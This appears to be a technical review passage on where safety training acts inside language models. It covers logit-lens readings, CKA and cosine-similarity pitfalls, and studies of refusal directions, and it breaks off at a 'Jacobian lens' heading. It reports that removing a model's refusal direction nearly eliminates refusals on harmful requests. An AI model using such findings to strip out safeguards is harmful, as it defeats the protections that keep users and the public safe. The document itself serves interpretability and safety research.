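# Do the last layers of aligned language models suppress harmful outputs? Evidence from the logit lens, direct logit attribution and the unembedding matrix

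## How a model turns its internal state into words, and what the hypothesis claims

Developers first train large language models such as Llama, Gemma and Qwen to continue text from the web and other sources, which produces a base model. They then train the base model to act as an assistant, and part of this second stage teaches it to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for malware or weapon instructions. A model trained to refuse such requests is called an aligned model.

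Researchers compare the base and aligned models to find out what safety training changed inside the network. One hypothesis is that it leaves the harmful content almost intact. The aligned model would still build up the harmful answer through most of its layers, much as the base model does, and then the last layers, or the final matrix that turns the internal state into word scores, would suppress it.

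Evidence on this hypothesis bears on three easily confused questions: at which layer refusal becomes visible, in which layers training changed the weights, and which layers the behaviour depends on. The answers can differ. For example, a weight change in layer 10 might cause a refusal that first becomes visible in layer 25.

### From text to the next word

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, such as "apolog", the start of "apologise". For each token in the input, the model carries a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, through a stack of layers. Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, has 32 layers. Researchers call the running vector at each position the residual stream.

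Each layer contains two kinds of component. Attention heads bring information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. MLPs (multi-layer perceptrons) work on each position separately: in their classic form they multiply the vector by one matrix, apply a nonlinear function and multiply by a second matrix. Heads and MLPs do not overwrite the residual stream. They add to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, write the state after layer ℓ as

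h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Attn_ℓ + MLP_ℓ

so the state after the last layer is the starting vector plus everything that any head or MLP added on the way.

Two steps remain. A final normalisation rescales the last state h to a standard size. The unembedding matrix W_U (also called the output head or lm_head) then multiplies it:

logits = W_U · norm(h)

W_U has one row for each token in the vocabulary. A token's logit, or raw score, is the dot product of its row with the normalised state. The softmax function converts logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results for all tokens. The software uses these probabilities to pick a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again for the next one. The logit lens applies the same formula to a state from a middle layer, which is possible because the formula accepts any vector of the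 right length.

A little algebra shows why the unembedding matrix and the layers are separate suspects. Write w for a token's row in W_U and s for the normalised final state. If training changes the row by Δw and the state by Δs, the token's logit changes by

Δw · s + w · Δs + Δw · Δs

The first term comes from the unembedding matrix alone. The second comes from the layers (or from the learned weights of the final normalisation), and the third requires both changes. A large second term doesn't show which layers produced Δs.

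### What counts as suppression

Suppose only two tokens could come next, one that opens a harmful answer and one that opens a refusal. The harmful token starts with a logit of 5 and the refusal token with a logit of 3. Training could give the refusal token the higher logit in two ways.

| | Harmful token's logit | Refusal token's logit | Probability of harmful token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5 | 3 | 0.88 |
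| Refusal token raised by 6 | 5 | 9 | 0.018 |
| Harmful token lowered by 6 | −1 | 3 | 0.018 |

The probabilities are identical because softmax depends only on the differences between logits, and the refusal token's logit is 4 higher in both cases. Only the last row shows suppression, because there a component lowered the harmful token's own logit. In the middle row, the harmful token's logit is unchanged and the refusal token's is higher. So a harmful token can become improbable in the last layers even if those layers don't lower its logit.

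Real vocabularies have tens of thousands of tokens or more, which only partly helps to distinguish raising the refusal token's logit from lowering the harmful token's. If the example includes a neutral third token with a logit of 2, raising the refusal logit by 6 cuts the neutral token's probability from 0.042 to 0.0009, while lowering the harmful logit by 6 raises that probability to 0.27. But lowering the harmful logit by 6 still gives exactly the same probabilities as raising every other logit by 6. A fall in a raw logit therefore means little by itself. A component that lowers all logits equally has no effect on the output, so a claim of suppression needs a reference point, such as the average logit across the vocabulary.

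### What the second stage of training changes

Assistant training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the developer trains the model on example requests with good answers, adjusting the weights to make each token of those answers more probable. Preference training follows. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, and the developer trains a separate reward model to predict their preferences, then adjusts the language model towards answers that score well. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, using a frozen copy of the starting model as the baseline.

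Each of these methods can change any weight in the network. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a way of carrying them out with less memory and compute, restricts the changes to matrices that the developer selects. It freezes the original weights and trains a small correction for each selected matrix, formed by multiplying two thin matrices. Developers usually select matrices in the attention heads and MLPs and leave the unembedding matrix, W_U, unchanged. If a model learned to refuse this way, its refusals cannot come from a change to W_U.

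Base models do not always comply with requests. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) tested three base models on 250 prompts from XSTest that sound dangerous but are harmless. By a search for stock refusal phrases, the base version of Qwen3-8B refused 17.2% of them, Llama-3.1-8B 6.0% and Gemma-2-9B 0.4%. They also tested the models on harmful requests from StrongREJECT, presented both plainly and in various disguises. A safety classifier judged only 33.3% of base Qwen's answers harmful, against 65.5% for Llama and 72.1% for Gemma. The remaining answers are not all refusals, because base models often ramble or repeat the question, and a classifier will label those answers safe. The XSTest figures are better evidence of actual refusals, though phrase matching is also imperfect.

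A base model can refuse for ordinary reasons. Chatbot transcripts have circulated on the web since late 2022, some developers filter unsafe text out of the pretraining data, and some add instructions and answers written by earlier chat models. Developers can also design pretraining to teach safety. *Beyond Safe Data*, a 2026 paper, reports that before any fine-tuning, attacks on one benchmark succeeded 9.89% of the time against an ordinary base model, compared with 2.92% and 1.01% for two base models whose pretraining included safety reflections. The difference between a base model and its aligned version is therefore often one of degree, and it varies by model family.

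### Recognising a harmful request and refusing it

A refusal is an answer that declines the request. Studies often count refusals by searching for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot". This misses refusals that are worded unusually and wrongly counts answers that apologise and then comply.

Any claim about layers needs to distinguish recognising that a request is harmful from refusing it. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined the residual stream of Llama-2-Chat-7B, Llama-3-Instruct-8B and Qwen2-Instruct-7B at two positions: the last token of the user's request, and the last of the formatting tokens that follow it and mark where the answer begins. At the end of the request, the states grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful, and harmful requests that the model answered lay close to those it refused. At the end of the formatting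 tokens, the states grouped instead by whether the model would refuse. Leaving out the formatting tokens lowered the refusal rate on harmful requests from 96.0% to 58.9% in Llama-3, by 14.7 percentage points in Llama-2 and by 16.7 points in Qwen2.

Groupings alone could be a coincidence of geometry, so Zhao and colleagues also changed the model's internal state directly. They appended a question such as "Could this user prompt cause harm?" to harmless requests and pushed the state in one of two directions. Pushing it along the direction that separates harmful from harmless requests moved the reply from "No" towards "Certainly", while pushing it along the direction associated with refusing still produced "No". The first push changed how the model classified the request and the second only made it decline, which is hard to explain if the two directions were a single signal.

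*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) defines a refusal direction as the model's average internal state on harmful requests minus its average state on harmless ones. Adding that vector to the residual stream makes a chat model refuse even harmless requests, although Barez and colleagues caution that it may not be the only way the network represents refusal.

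### Where the hypothesis came from

The idea that the change is at the end of the network grew out of an older idea about training data. In *LIMA* (May 2023), Zhou, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 examples. Human judges found its answers as good as GPT-4's or better in 43% of comparisons. Zhou and colleagues took this as support for their superficial alignment hypothesis: a model acquires its knowledge and capabilities almost entirely in pretraining, and alignment "teaches it which subdistribution of formats should be used" with users. Safety was a minor part of the experiment, with only 13 toxic or malevolent training prompts, each paired with a partial or full refusal. The resulting model answered safely on 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, but on only 6 of the 10 among them with malicious intent.

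*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, by Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, provided more direct evidence in December 2023. They had Llama-2-7b-chat answer 1,000 queries, then checked how the base model ranked each token the chat model had chosen. The chat model's token was the base model's first choice at 77.7% of positions and among its top three at 92.2%. The tokens whose rank changed most related to style and safety, such as "However", "cannot" and "sorry", and they clustered near the start of the answer.

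That 77.7% is an average over every position in every answer, but a refusal can depend on one or two opening tokens. Even a base model tends to continue a refusal once it has started. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) reports that the base versions of Llama-2 and Gemma produce harmful text less often when the experimenter supplies the first words of a refusal. In that literature, "shallow" refers to the first few tokens of the answer, not to the number of network layers involved.

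Neither Zhou and colleagues nor Lin and colleagues located the change in particular layers. Alignment that needs few examples or alters few tokens could still change weights in any layer. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, a 2026 paper that tries to define the hypothesis precisely, objects that supporters have made three unrelated kinds of argument (few examples suffice, few parameters need updating, prompting alone can do the job) and that terms such as "knowledge" lack a clear meaning. Going from "superficial" to "in the last layers" is a further conjecture that needs its own evidence.

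### Four claims about where the change sits

The most extreme version of the hypothesis places the change in the unembedding matrix, W_U. The final state stays the same, but new rows in W_U turn it into different scores. In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) tested whether such a change could be enough. They froze every layer of base Llama-2 and trained only a correction to its output matrix, to match the next-token probabilities of Llama-2-chat as closely as possible. Measured harm on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, fell from 0.66 to 0.00 for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 0.80 to 0.00 for the 13-billion-parameter model, matching the chat versions. On grade-school mathematics problems, however, the smaller model improved from 3.7% correct to only 14.0%, compared with 23.0% for the chat model.

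A new matrix can only reweight information already in the base model's final state, so the frozen layers must have supplied enough to tell when to refuse. But Chen and colleagues built their matrix to produce refusals, so their experiment does not show that Meta's own safety training made its change in the same place.

A less extreme claim is that the change occurs in the late layers, from about 60% of the depth to the output (roughly layer 19 onwards in a 32-layer model), where the heads and MLPs learn to turn an unchanged earlier state into a refusal. Work on instruction tuning in general provides some support. Zhou (2026), in *The Convergence Gap*, compared six pairs of pretrained and instruction-tuned models and found that the tuned models' next-token predictions settle in later layers. Of the parts tested, late MLPs had the strongest influence on this delay. But the finding concerns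 how models learn to follow instructions, and training could change formatting and tone in the late layers without also creating refusal there.

A third account is that the late layers only express an outcome that earlier layers have already fixed. On this account, training changes something in the early or middle layers, so the state that reaches the late layers already differs from the base model's. The late layers then turn that difference into words, possibly with weights that training hardly changed. Of the three models Zhao and colleagues studied, Llama-3 and Qwen2 showed the grouping by refusal in early layers, while Llama-2 showed it only in later ones. Nguyen and colleagues interpret their results on Llama-3.1-8B similarly, with early layers detecting harm and layers from 16 onwards carrying out the refusal. Layer 16 is halfway through the model, well before the late layers.

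Their evidence comes from activation patching, in which the experimenter replaces an internal state in one run with the state from another and observes how the output changes. The effect on refusal peaked in late layers in all three model families. This is weak evidence that the decision to refuse arises there, because a state taken from just before the output already contains most of the answer, and swapping it in will change the answer wherever the decision arose. Late peaks are also weak evidence when researchers only measure signals without changing the model's internal state. *When Safety Speaks a Language*, a 2026 study of safety signals in eight languages, finds that such signals peak mostly in late layers in Llama, Qwen and Gemma, but this would happen whether late layers produced the refusal or only converted an earlier decision into words.

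The last possibility is that the change is spread through the network. The training method seems to matter a good deal. Nguyen and colleagues trained the same three base models in three ways: plain supervised fine-tuning, fine-tuning on written reasoning about whether a request is safe, and a preference method called ORPO. In Llama, a single attention head in layer 30 had the largest role after plain fine-tuning, and it worked against refusal. After fine-tuning on reasoning, the MLP in layer 31 had the largest role, while ORPO spread the effect thinly over many MLPs. In Gemma, every component tested had a similar effect after both plain fine-tuning and ORPO. If these results hold up, refusal may have no single location that is the same across aligned models. However, ORPO needs pairs of good and bad answers, so its models trained on 11,179 prompts and the others on 20,000, and this difference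 in data could explain some of the contrast.

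## Why similar middle layers do not rule out a late change

Comparisons of a base model with its aligned version often find similar internal states in the middle layers. If safety training had changed only the late layers, the middle layers would match perfectly. The late-change hypothesis therefore predicts a close match, and finding one does not show that training left the whole network nearly unchanged. Some rival accounts also predict a close match, so the similarity alone does not confirm a late change.

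### If the middle states were identical

Take a middle layer m, such as layer 16 of 32. The final state is the state at layer m plus everything that the later heads and MLPs add:

h_L = h_m + Σ (Attn_ℓ + MLP_ℓ), summed over layers m+1 to L

Now run both models on the same text and write Δ for the aligned model's value minus the base model's:

Δh_L = Δh_m + Σ (ΔAttn_ℓ + ΔMLP_ℓ)

Suppose the two models have exactly the same state at layer m at every token position, so Δh_m is zero. The later layers then receive the same inputs in both models, and would produce the same outputs if their weights were also the same. So if the models still give the next token different probabilities, training must have changed some weight after layer m, whether in a head, an MLP, a normalisation step or the unembedding matrix W_U.

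The condition has to hold at every position because attention heads bring in information from earlier positions. Training might change layer 5's output at the word "malware", and a head in layer 20 might then carry that difference to the last token. Comparing the models' layer 16 states only at the last token would miss it. The two texts must also match token for token. Once the base model has written "Sure" and the aligned model "Sorry", their states will differ regardless of what training did to the weights.

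Real pairs of models rarely meet this condition unless the developer froze the early layers during training. Their states are usually close but not equal, so the proof does not apply.

### How much a small difference can matter

Researchers often measure closeness by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. If two vectors both have length r and their cosine similarity is c, the distance between them is

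r × √(2 × (1 − c))

Two states of length 100 with a cosine similarity of 0.995 are still 10 units apart (100 × √(2 − 2 × 0.995) = 10).

A difference of 10 units could change the whole answer if it lies along a direction that later layers turn into a refusal, but it has no effect if no later component responds to that direction. The distance between one model's average states on harmful and harmless requests is a better yardstick than the length of the state. This distance is the length of Arditi and colleagues' refusal direction, which is large enough to make chat models refuse harmless requests when added to their states.

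Later layers can also enlarge a small difference between middle-layer states. If two states of length 100 differ by 1 unit, their cosine similarity is 0.99995, which most people would round to 1. If each of the next 16 layers increased that difference by 20%, it would grow to about 18 units.

### How similarity scores mislead

Cosine similarity can also mislead in language models because a few dimensions of the state can have much larger values than the rest. *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) found that one to three such dimensions often dominate the score, and that these are not the dimensions that matter most to the model's behaviour. For example, two states of length 100 that both have the value 99 in one dimension have a cosine similarity of 0.98, even if they are perpendicular in all the others. Standardising each dimension, by subtracting its mean and dividing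 by its standard deviation, corrects for this.

Another common measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares whole sets of states. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced it as a way of comparing neural networks. The researcher runs n texts through both models, stores one state per text as the rows of two matrices X and Y, and subtracts the mean from each column. The usual linear version is then

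CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. This is equivalent to tabulating how similar each text's state is to every other text's state in one model, doing the same for the other model, and comparing the two tables. A score of 1 means that the tables match up to scale.

Rotating or uniformly rescaling a model's states doesn't change CKA, so a score of 1 doesn't mean the states are equal. If one model's states were a rotated copy of the other's, the score would be 1, but the same unembedding matrix would generally produce different logits for the two models. The proof about identical middle states therefore doesn't apply to states that are only known to have a CKA score of 1.

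CKA also gives little weight to directions along which the states vary little. Suppose states vary along two directions, topic and harmfulness, with a variance of 100 for topic and 10 for harmfulness. If we delete harmfulness completely from one copy of the data, the CKA between the copy and the original is

100² / (√(100² + 10²) × 100) ≈ 0.995

The similarity score weights each direction by the square of its variance, so a direction with a tenth of another's variance gets a hundredth of its weight. Here, losing all information about harm lowers the score by only half a percentage point.

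Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, found this problem in BERT, an older language model. They deleted principal components (the directions of variation, ranked by variance) from the last layer's states, starting with the smallest. Their threshold for a detectable change was the CKA distance between two copies of BERT trained from different random starting weights. CKA distance reached this threshold only after they had deleted 97% of the components. By then, the accuracy of a simple sentiment classifier trained on the states had fallen from 80% to 63%, where guessing gives 50%. Orthogonal Procrustes distance, the gap that remains after rotating one set of states to fit the other as closely as possible, reached its own threshold earlier, at about 85% of components, when accuracy was 70%.

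CKA is much more sensitive to the largest components. Deleting only the top component of a synthetic dataset in *Geometric Stability* (2026) cut CKA from 1.000 to 0.273. Low scores can therefore be misleading too. Davari, Horoi and colleagues proved in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (2022) that moving a single point far enough from the rest can drive CKA close to zero in a large dataset, even when the next layer's weights are perpendicular to the movement and it therefore has no effect on the network. They also used optimisation to push CKA up or down with little change in what the networks did.

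A model's behaviour can change greatly while its CKA scores stay nearly perfect. *PRISM* (Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. In Llama-3.1-8B, CKA stayed above 0.999 at every layer on three kinds of text, while the share of maths problems solved rose from 43.1% to 64.6%. In Nemotron-H, which also has 8 billion parameters, CKA again stayed above 0.999 and the share rose from 61.6% to 83.0%.

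These similarity scores were as high at the last layer as in the middle. If a high score in the middle meant that the change came later, a high score at the last layer would mean that the entire change was in the unembedding matrix. That is unlikely for Nemotron-H, because reinforcement learning changed about 6% of its attention and MLP weights by more than 1%. A simpler explanation is that the score is insensitive to the differences that mattered. Runwal and colleagues studied maths rather than refusal, and they averaged each text's states over all its tokens before comparing them. In a 200-token prompt, this shrinks a difference of 10 units at one token to 0.05.

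### A change in the unembedding matrix alone

A change confined to the unembedding matrix W_U is the extreme case of a late change, because it leaves every hidden state unchanged. A toy model shows that even a small change to W_U can alter the output. The model's final hidden state has two coordinates, task and harm. Task is high when the user asks for something, and harm is high when the request is harmful. A harmful request gives the state (3, 2) and a harmless one gives (3, 0).

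In the base model, the row of W_U for the token "Sure" is (1, 0), so its logit equals task. The row for "Sorry" is (0, 0), so its logit is always 0. Training changes the "Sorry" row to (0, 2), so that token's logit becomes 2 × harm.

| | State (task, harm) | "Sure" logit | "Sorry" logit before | "Sorry" logit after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | (3, 2) | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| Harmless request | (3, 0) | 3 | 0 | 0 |

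The edit raises the probability of "Sorry" from 0.05 to 0.73 on the harmful request and changes nothing on the harmless one. It is called a rank-one edit because the correction to W_U is a single column, which selects the token "Sorry", multiplied by a single row, which selects the harm coordinate. The example leaves out the final normalisation, but a plain rescaling would divide both logits by the same positive number and leave their order unchanged.

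This edit raises the refusal token's logit and does not suppress any other token. Training could instead reach the same probabilities through suppression, by changing the "Sure" row to (1, −2). On the harmful request, "Sure" would then have a logit of −1 and "Sorry" a logit of 0.

Both edited models have the same hidden states as the base model at every layer and on every prompt, so no comparison of hidden states would detect the edits. The edits work only because the base model's final hidden state already contains a usable harm coordinate. Chen and colleagues' success with a retrained output matrix suggests that the final states of real base models contain one.

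### What a comparison has to specify

A claim that the middle layers are "99% similar" means little unless we know which prompts were used. Safety training might change the hidden states a great deal on harmful requests and hardly at all on other text. If 1% of the prompts are harmful and the cosine similarity is 0.8 on those and 1 on the rest, the average is 0.998. It is more useful to report the similarity on harmful requests separately, with harmless requests of similar length and wording as a control.

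Token positions matter for the same reason. In the models that Zhao and colleagues studied, the grouping by refusal appeared at the end of the chat template's formatting tokens, which follow the request. A comparison that stops at the last word of the request could therefore miss the states that matter most to refusal. States may also be interchangeable between the two models at one position but not at another.

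Chat templates complicate comparisons between base and aligned models, because the base model may never have been trained on the template. If both models get the template, the base model has to process unfamiliar tokens. If each model gets its own format, the inputs differ, which causes some of the difference in their states. Neither choice is clearly right, so it is safest to try both and check whether the conclusion holds.

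Cosine similarity and CKA describe the overall geometry of the states. A classifier that detects harmful requests equally well in both models shows only that both contain the information. Neither kind of measurement can establish whether the later layers use that information in the same way, so researchers have to test this by changing a state and observing the output.

### Truthfulness and refusal in the same models

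Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, show how much the answer depends on what researchers compare. They studied three versions of Llama-3.1-8B: the base model, one with supervised fine-tuning only, and the fully trained Instruct model. For each, they computed a truthfulness direction at layer 12 by subtracting the average hidden state on false statements from the average on true ones.

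The truthfulness directions were very similar in all three models. A classifier built from the base model's direction sorted the Instruct model's states into true and false about as accurately as one built from the Instruct model's own states. Across six datasets, its accuracy ranged from 2.3 percentage points lower to 3.8 points higher. Adding the base model's direction to the Instruct model's states flipped the model's true/false answers about as effectively as adding the Instruct model's own direction.

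Du and colleagues then computed a refusal direction for each model from 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests. This time, the base model's direction had very low cosine similarity with those of the two trained versions. To test whether the directions had the same effect, they removed each one from the aligned model's states on harmful requests, at all layers and positions, and added each one to its states on harmless requests. The table gives the percentage of requests that each aligned model refused.

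| Aligned model | Harmful, no intervention | Harmful, own direction removed | Harmful, base direction removed | Harmless, own direction added | Harmless, base direction added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98 | 1 | 95 | 100 | 8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98 | 0 | 87 | 75 | 9 |
| Qwen1.5-0.5B | 85 | 4 | 13 | 68 | 27 |

In Llama and Gemma, removing the aligned model's refusal direction almost eliminated refusals, while removing the base model's refusal direction left most of them in place. Du and colleagues conclude that training changes the refusal direction and that the base model's version has limited use in the aligned model. The Qwen results support this less strongly, because removing the base model's direction there cut refusals from 85% to 13%.

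The low cosine similarity in Llama may also partly reflect a comparison between a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction. Du and colleagues chose the layer and token position at which each direction worked best. All three Llama directions come from layer 11, but the base model's comes from the fourth-to-last token of the prompt, the fine-tuned model's from the second-to-last and the Instruct model's from the last. The prompt formats also differed, and in the base model's short plain-text format, the fourth-to-last token is probably part of the request itself, where Zhao and colleagues found that aligned models' states group by harmfulness rather than by refusal.

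Position can't be the whole explanation, however, because in Gemma the base model's direction transferred poorly even though both directions come from the last token and the same layer.

Layers 11 and 12 are about a third of the way through Llama, so the base and aligned models look nearly the same on truthfulness and very different on refusal at almost the same depth. A general similarity score could easily be high at this depth, because refusal is only one of many things the state encodes.

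Similar locations don't guarantee interchangeable states either. Du and colleagues used activation patching to map which layers and positions affect Llama's true/false judgements, and the maps for the base and Instruct models had correlations of at least 0.98 on all seven datasets. Yet when they moved states between base and trained models, base states almost always worked in the trained models, while states from the trained models often failed in the base model.

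### Reusing a dictionary of concepts

Earlier evidence for similar middle layers came from sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a small network trained to rebuild a model's internal state as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope that each direction corresponds to a recognisable concept. In *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models* (July 2024), Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues tested whether an SAE trained on a base model also works on its chat version.

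They trained SAEs on a middle layer (layer 16 in Mistral-7B). They then replaced the chat model's state at that layer with the SAE's reconstruction and measured how well the model still predicted text. In Mistral-7B and Qwen1.5-0.5B, the base model's SAE worked almost as well as one trained on the chat model. The base SAE did not transfer in the first version of Gemma 2B, where fine-tuning had changed the weights unusually heavily.

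Kissane and colleagues took this as suggestive evidence that the residual streams of base and chat models are often extremely similar. But most of their test text came from the Pile, a general pretraining dataset, without chat formatting. A further test used about 50 ordinary instructions, and none of the tests used a set of harmful requests. Kissane and colleagues also excluded tokens with unusually large states, less than 1% of the total, because the SAEs could not reconstruct them across models. Reconstruction could be good on average over tens of thousands of tokens even if the models differed greatly at the few tokens just before a refusal. Kissane and colleagues also asked what makes chat models refuse if the residual streams are so similar.

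Later work has tried to isolate the differences between base and chat models. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) studies crosscoders, which learn one dictionary for both models so that researchers can track which concepts shift or appear during fine-tuning. *SAE on activation differences*, a preliminary report, describes an SAE trained on the difference between the two models' states. Some of the directions it learned correspond to specific changes in behaviour between the models. This supports the idea that a small difference in states can matter, though it doesn't show which layers produced the difference.

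### Why similarity does not prove a late change

If similar middle layers don't rule out a late change, they don't establish one either. Write F for everything a model does after layer m, up to and including the logits. The difference between the two models' logits splits into two parts:

F_aligned(h_aligned) − F_base(h_base)
= [F_aligned(h_aligned) − F_base(h_aligned)] + [F_base(h_aligned) − F_base(h_base)]

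The bracket containing F_aligned measures the effect of changing the late weights while the middle state stays fixed. The other bracket measures the effect of changing the middle state while keeping the base model's late weights. A late change requires the F_aligned bracket to be large. Even if a similarity score shows that h_aligned and h_base are close by some measure, the other bracket can be large. In the earlier example, a 1-unit difference grew to 18 units over 16 later layers. This growth can occur without any change to those layers' weights, so the whole effect could come from training in layers 1 to 16.

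A large difference in the late layers does not prove that the change began there either, since a small early change can grow as it passes through the network. The layers that change most may also not be the ones that matter most. In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models of up to 7 billion parameters on sentiment classification, translation and question answering. The models' internal states changed most in roughly the last tenth of the layers. They then estimated how much each connection between components contributed to the task, and found that the size of a layer's change was only weakly related to its importance. None of the tasks involved safety, so refusal could behave differently.

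The clearest evidence against a late change as the cause of refusal would be if the base model's late layers, given the aligned model's middle states, produced refusals as often as the aligned model does. Training the late weights would then be unnecessary. It would also be evidence against a late change if the aligned model's late layers stopped producing refusals when given the base model's middle states, because the late changes would then be insufficient on their own. If the unembedding matrix W_U is identical in the two models, the change cannot be in that matrix.

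Du and colleagues' results are some evidence against the view that safety training changes only the late layers. Adding the Instruct model's refusal direction at layer 11 made that model refuse every harmless request in the test, so its later layers turn a difference at that depth into a refusal. Du and colleagues also cite earlier work in which a refusal direction taken from an instruct model worked in the base model. This suggests that a base model's later layers can already produce a refusal when they receive the right state. It doesn't show that safety training works by producing that state, because an artificial intervention can trigger behaviour that the model normally produces through a different mechanism.

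## The logit lens: how it works and where it misleads

The logit lens turns a model's internal state into words, which similarity scores between two models' states cannot do. It is therefore the usual tool for testing whether a harmful answer forms in the middle layers and disappears at the end. The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist introduced it in 2020 and found that in GPT-2 the readings move fairly steadily towards the final answer from layer to layer, as Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues recount in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023).

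### The procedure

1. Run the model on a prompt and store the residual stream h_ℓ after layer ℓ. The usual position is the last token of the prompt, where the model predicts the first token of its answer.
2. Apply the model's final normalisation to h_ℓ.
3. Multiply the result by the unembedding matrix W_U.
4. Record a token's rank, its probability, or the difference between two tokens' logits.
5. Repeat for every layer and plot the results.

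The full model computes

logits = W_U · norm(h_ℓ + everything that later layers add)

and the logit lens leaves out the later layers' additions. A reading at layer 16 of 32 is therefore what the model would output if layers 17 to 32 added nothing. Developers don't train models to work that way, so the reading may not mean anything.

At the last layer, the lens skips no layers, so it must reproduce the model's real output exactly. Checking this matters for claims about late suppression, because a mistake at the last layer can create or hide a drop. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026) studied how Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct handles instructions not to use a particular word. The first version of the paper applied the final normalisation twice at the last layer. Rana corrected this, reran the experiments and now checks the last layer on every prompt.

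A token's rank and probability can fall even when its own logit has barely changed, because other tokens' logits have risen. The difference between a harmful token's logit and a refusal token's logit doesn't depend on the rest of the vocabulary, but it doesn't show which of the two logits changed.

### One curve, several causes

In a toy model, the state has only two coordinates. The row of W_U for "Sure", which opens a harmful answer, is (2, 0), and the row for "Sorry" is (0, 2). The final normalisation divides the state by its root mean square, as in Llama and Qwen.

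On a harmful request, the state after layer 16 is (3, 1). Its root mean square is √((9 + 1) / 2) ≈ 2.24, so the normalised state is (1.34, 0.45) and the logits are 2.68 and 0.89. Layers 17 to 24 then add (0, 2), and layers 25 to 32 add (0, 6).

| Layer | State | "Sure" logit | "Sorry" logit | Probability of "Sure" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | (3, 1) | 2.68 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| 24 | (3, 3) | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.50 |
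| 32 | (3, 9) | 0.89 | 2.68 | 0.14 |

No layer wrote against "Sure", whose coordinate stays at 3 throughout. Even its raw logit falls, which looks like suppression, because the later layers lengthened the state by adding to the "Sorry" coordinate and the normalisation then scaled down everything else.

Suppose instead that layers 17 to 24 add (−2, 0) and layers 25 to 32 add (−2/3, 0). The states become (1, 1) and (1/3, 1), which point in the same directions as (3, 3) and (3, 9). Normalisation removes the difference in length, so the logits and probabilities would be the same as those in the table. This time, however, the later layers did suppress "Sure". The logit lens can't distinguish the two cases, so researchers have to measure what each component added.

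At least three other mechanisms could produce a similar curve:

- Earlier layers may already have settled on refusing, and stored this in a direction that W_U doesn't read as either token. The later layers only turn it into "Sorry".
- "Sure" may be a default opening that the middle layers favour for any request. Asked for the capital of France, the model might show the same early lead for "Sure" before "Paris" overtakes it.
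- The direction that W_U reads as "Sure" may mean something else at layer 16, such as "the user has asked for something". The model may never have been preparing to write "Sure".

A word's probability can also fall in the late layers when the word is harmless. In Rana's experiments, the forbidden word was a harmless one such as "Paris", and when Qwen obeyed the instruction not to use it, the word's probability typically peaked around layer 25 of 28 and then fell.

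### The tuned lens

The logit lens can fail in practice because middle layers don't always share the output's coordinates. Belrose and colleagues found that in more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, two older open models, the top token was often the input token. In their GPT-Neo-2.7B example, the lens gives no interpretable predictions before layer 21. One cause they identify is that later layers may add a large average amount that the lens leaves out. The other is that the way a model represents information drifts from layer to layer, often with a sharp change at the end.

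Their tuned lens corrects for both by learning a matrix A_ℓ and a vector b_ℓ for each layer:

tuned lens(h_ℓ) = W_U · norm(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ)

Training leaves the model's weights frozen and adjusts only A_ℓ and b_ℓ, so that the reading matches the model's final probabilities as closely as possible on ordinary text. *Darkness Visible* (2026) reports that in tests on a 12-layer model, the tuned lens's top token at layer 5 was correct 16.2% of the time, compared with 8.6% for the logit lens. At the last layer, both scored 39.0%.

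The training target also introduces a bias. Suppose layer 8 encodes only that a request is harmful, and layers 25 to 32 turn that into a refusal. If the lens's training text contains enough refusals, the lens can learn to associate harmful requests with "Sorry" and display "Sorry" at layer 8, before the model has computed it. The lens may not learn this association from text with few refusals, so the layer at which refusal seems to appear can depend on its training text.

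*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) reports this skipping ahead in Claude Sonnet 4.5. To answer one question, the model first identifies Mars and then its colour. The tuned lens skipped "Mars" and gave "red" as its top token from 38% of the model's depth onwards. In roughly the first third of the layers, almost all of the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens came from b_ℓ, which is the same for every input.

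The tuned lens seems to rely on information that the model uses. Belrose and colleagues removed directions one at a time from layer 18 of Pythia-410M, and the directions that most affected the lens also tended to affect the model most, with a rank correlation of 0.89. But the lens can use that information at an earlier layer than the model does.

### The Jacobian lens

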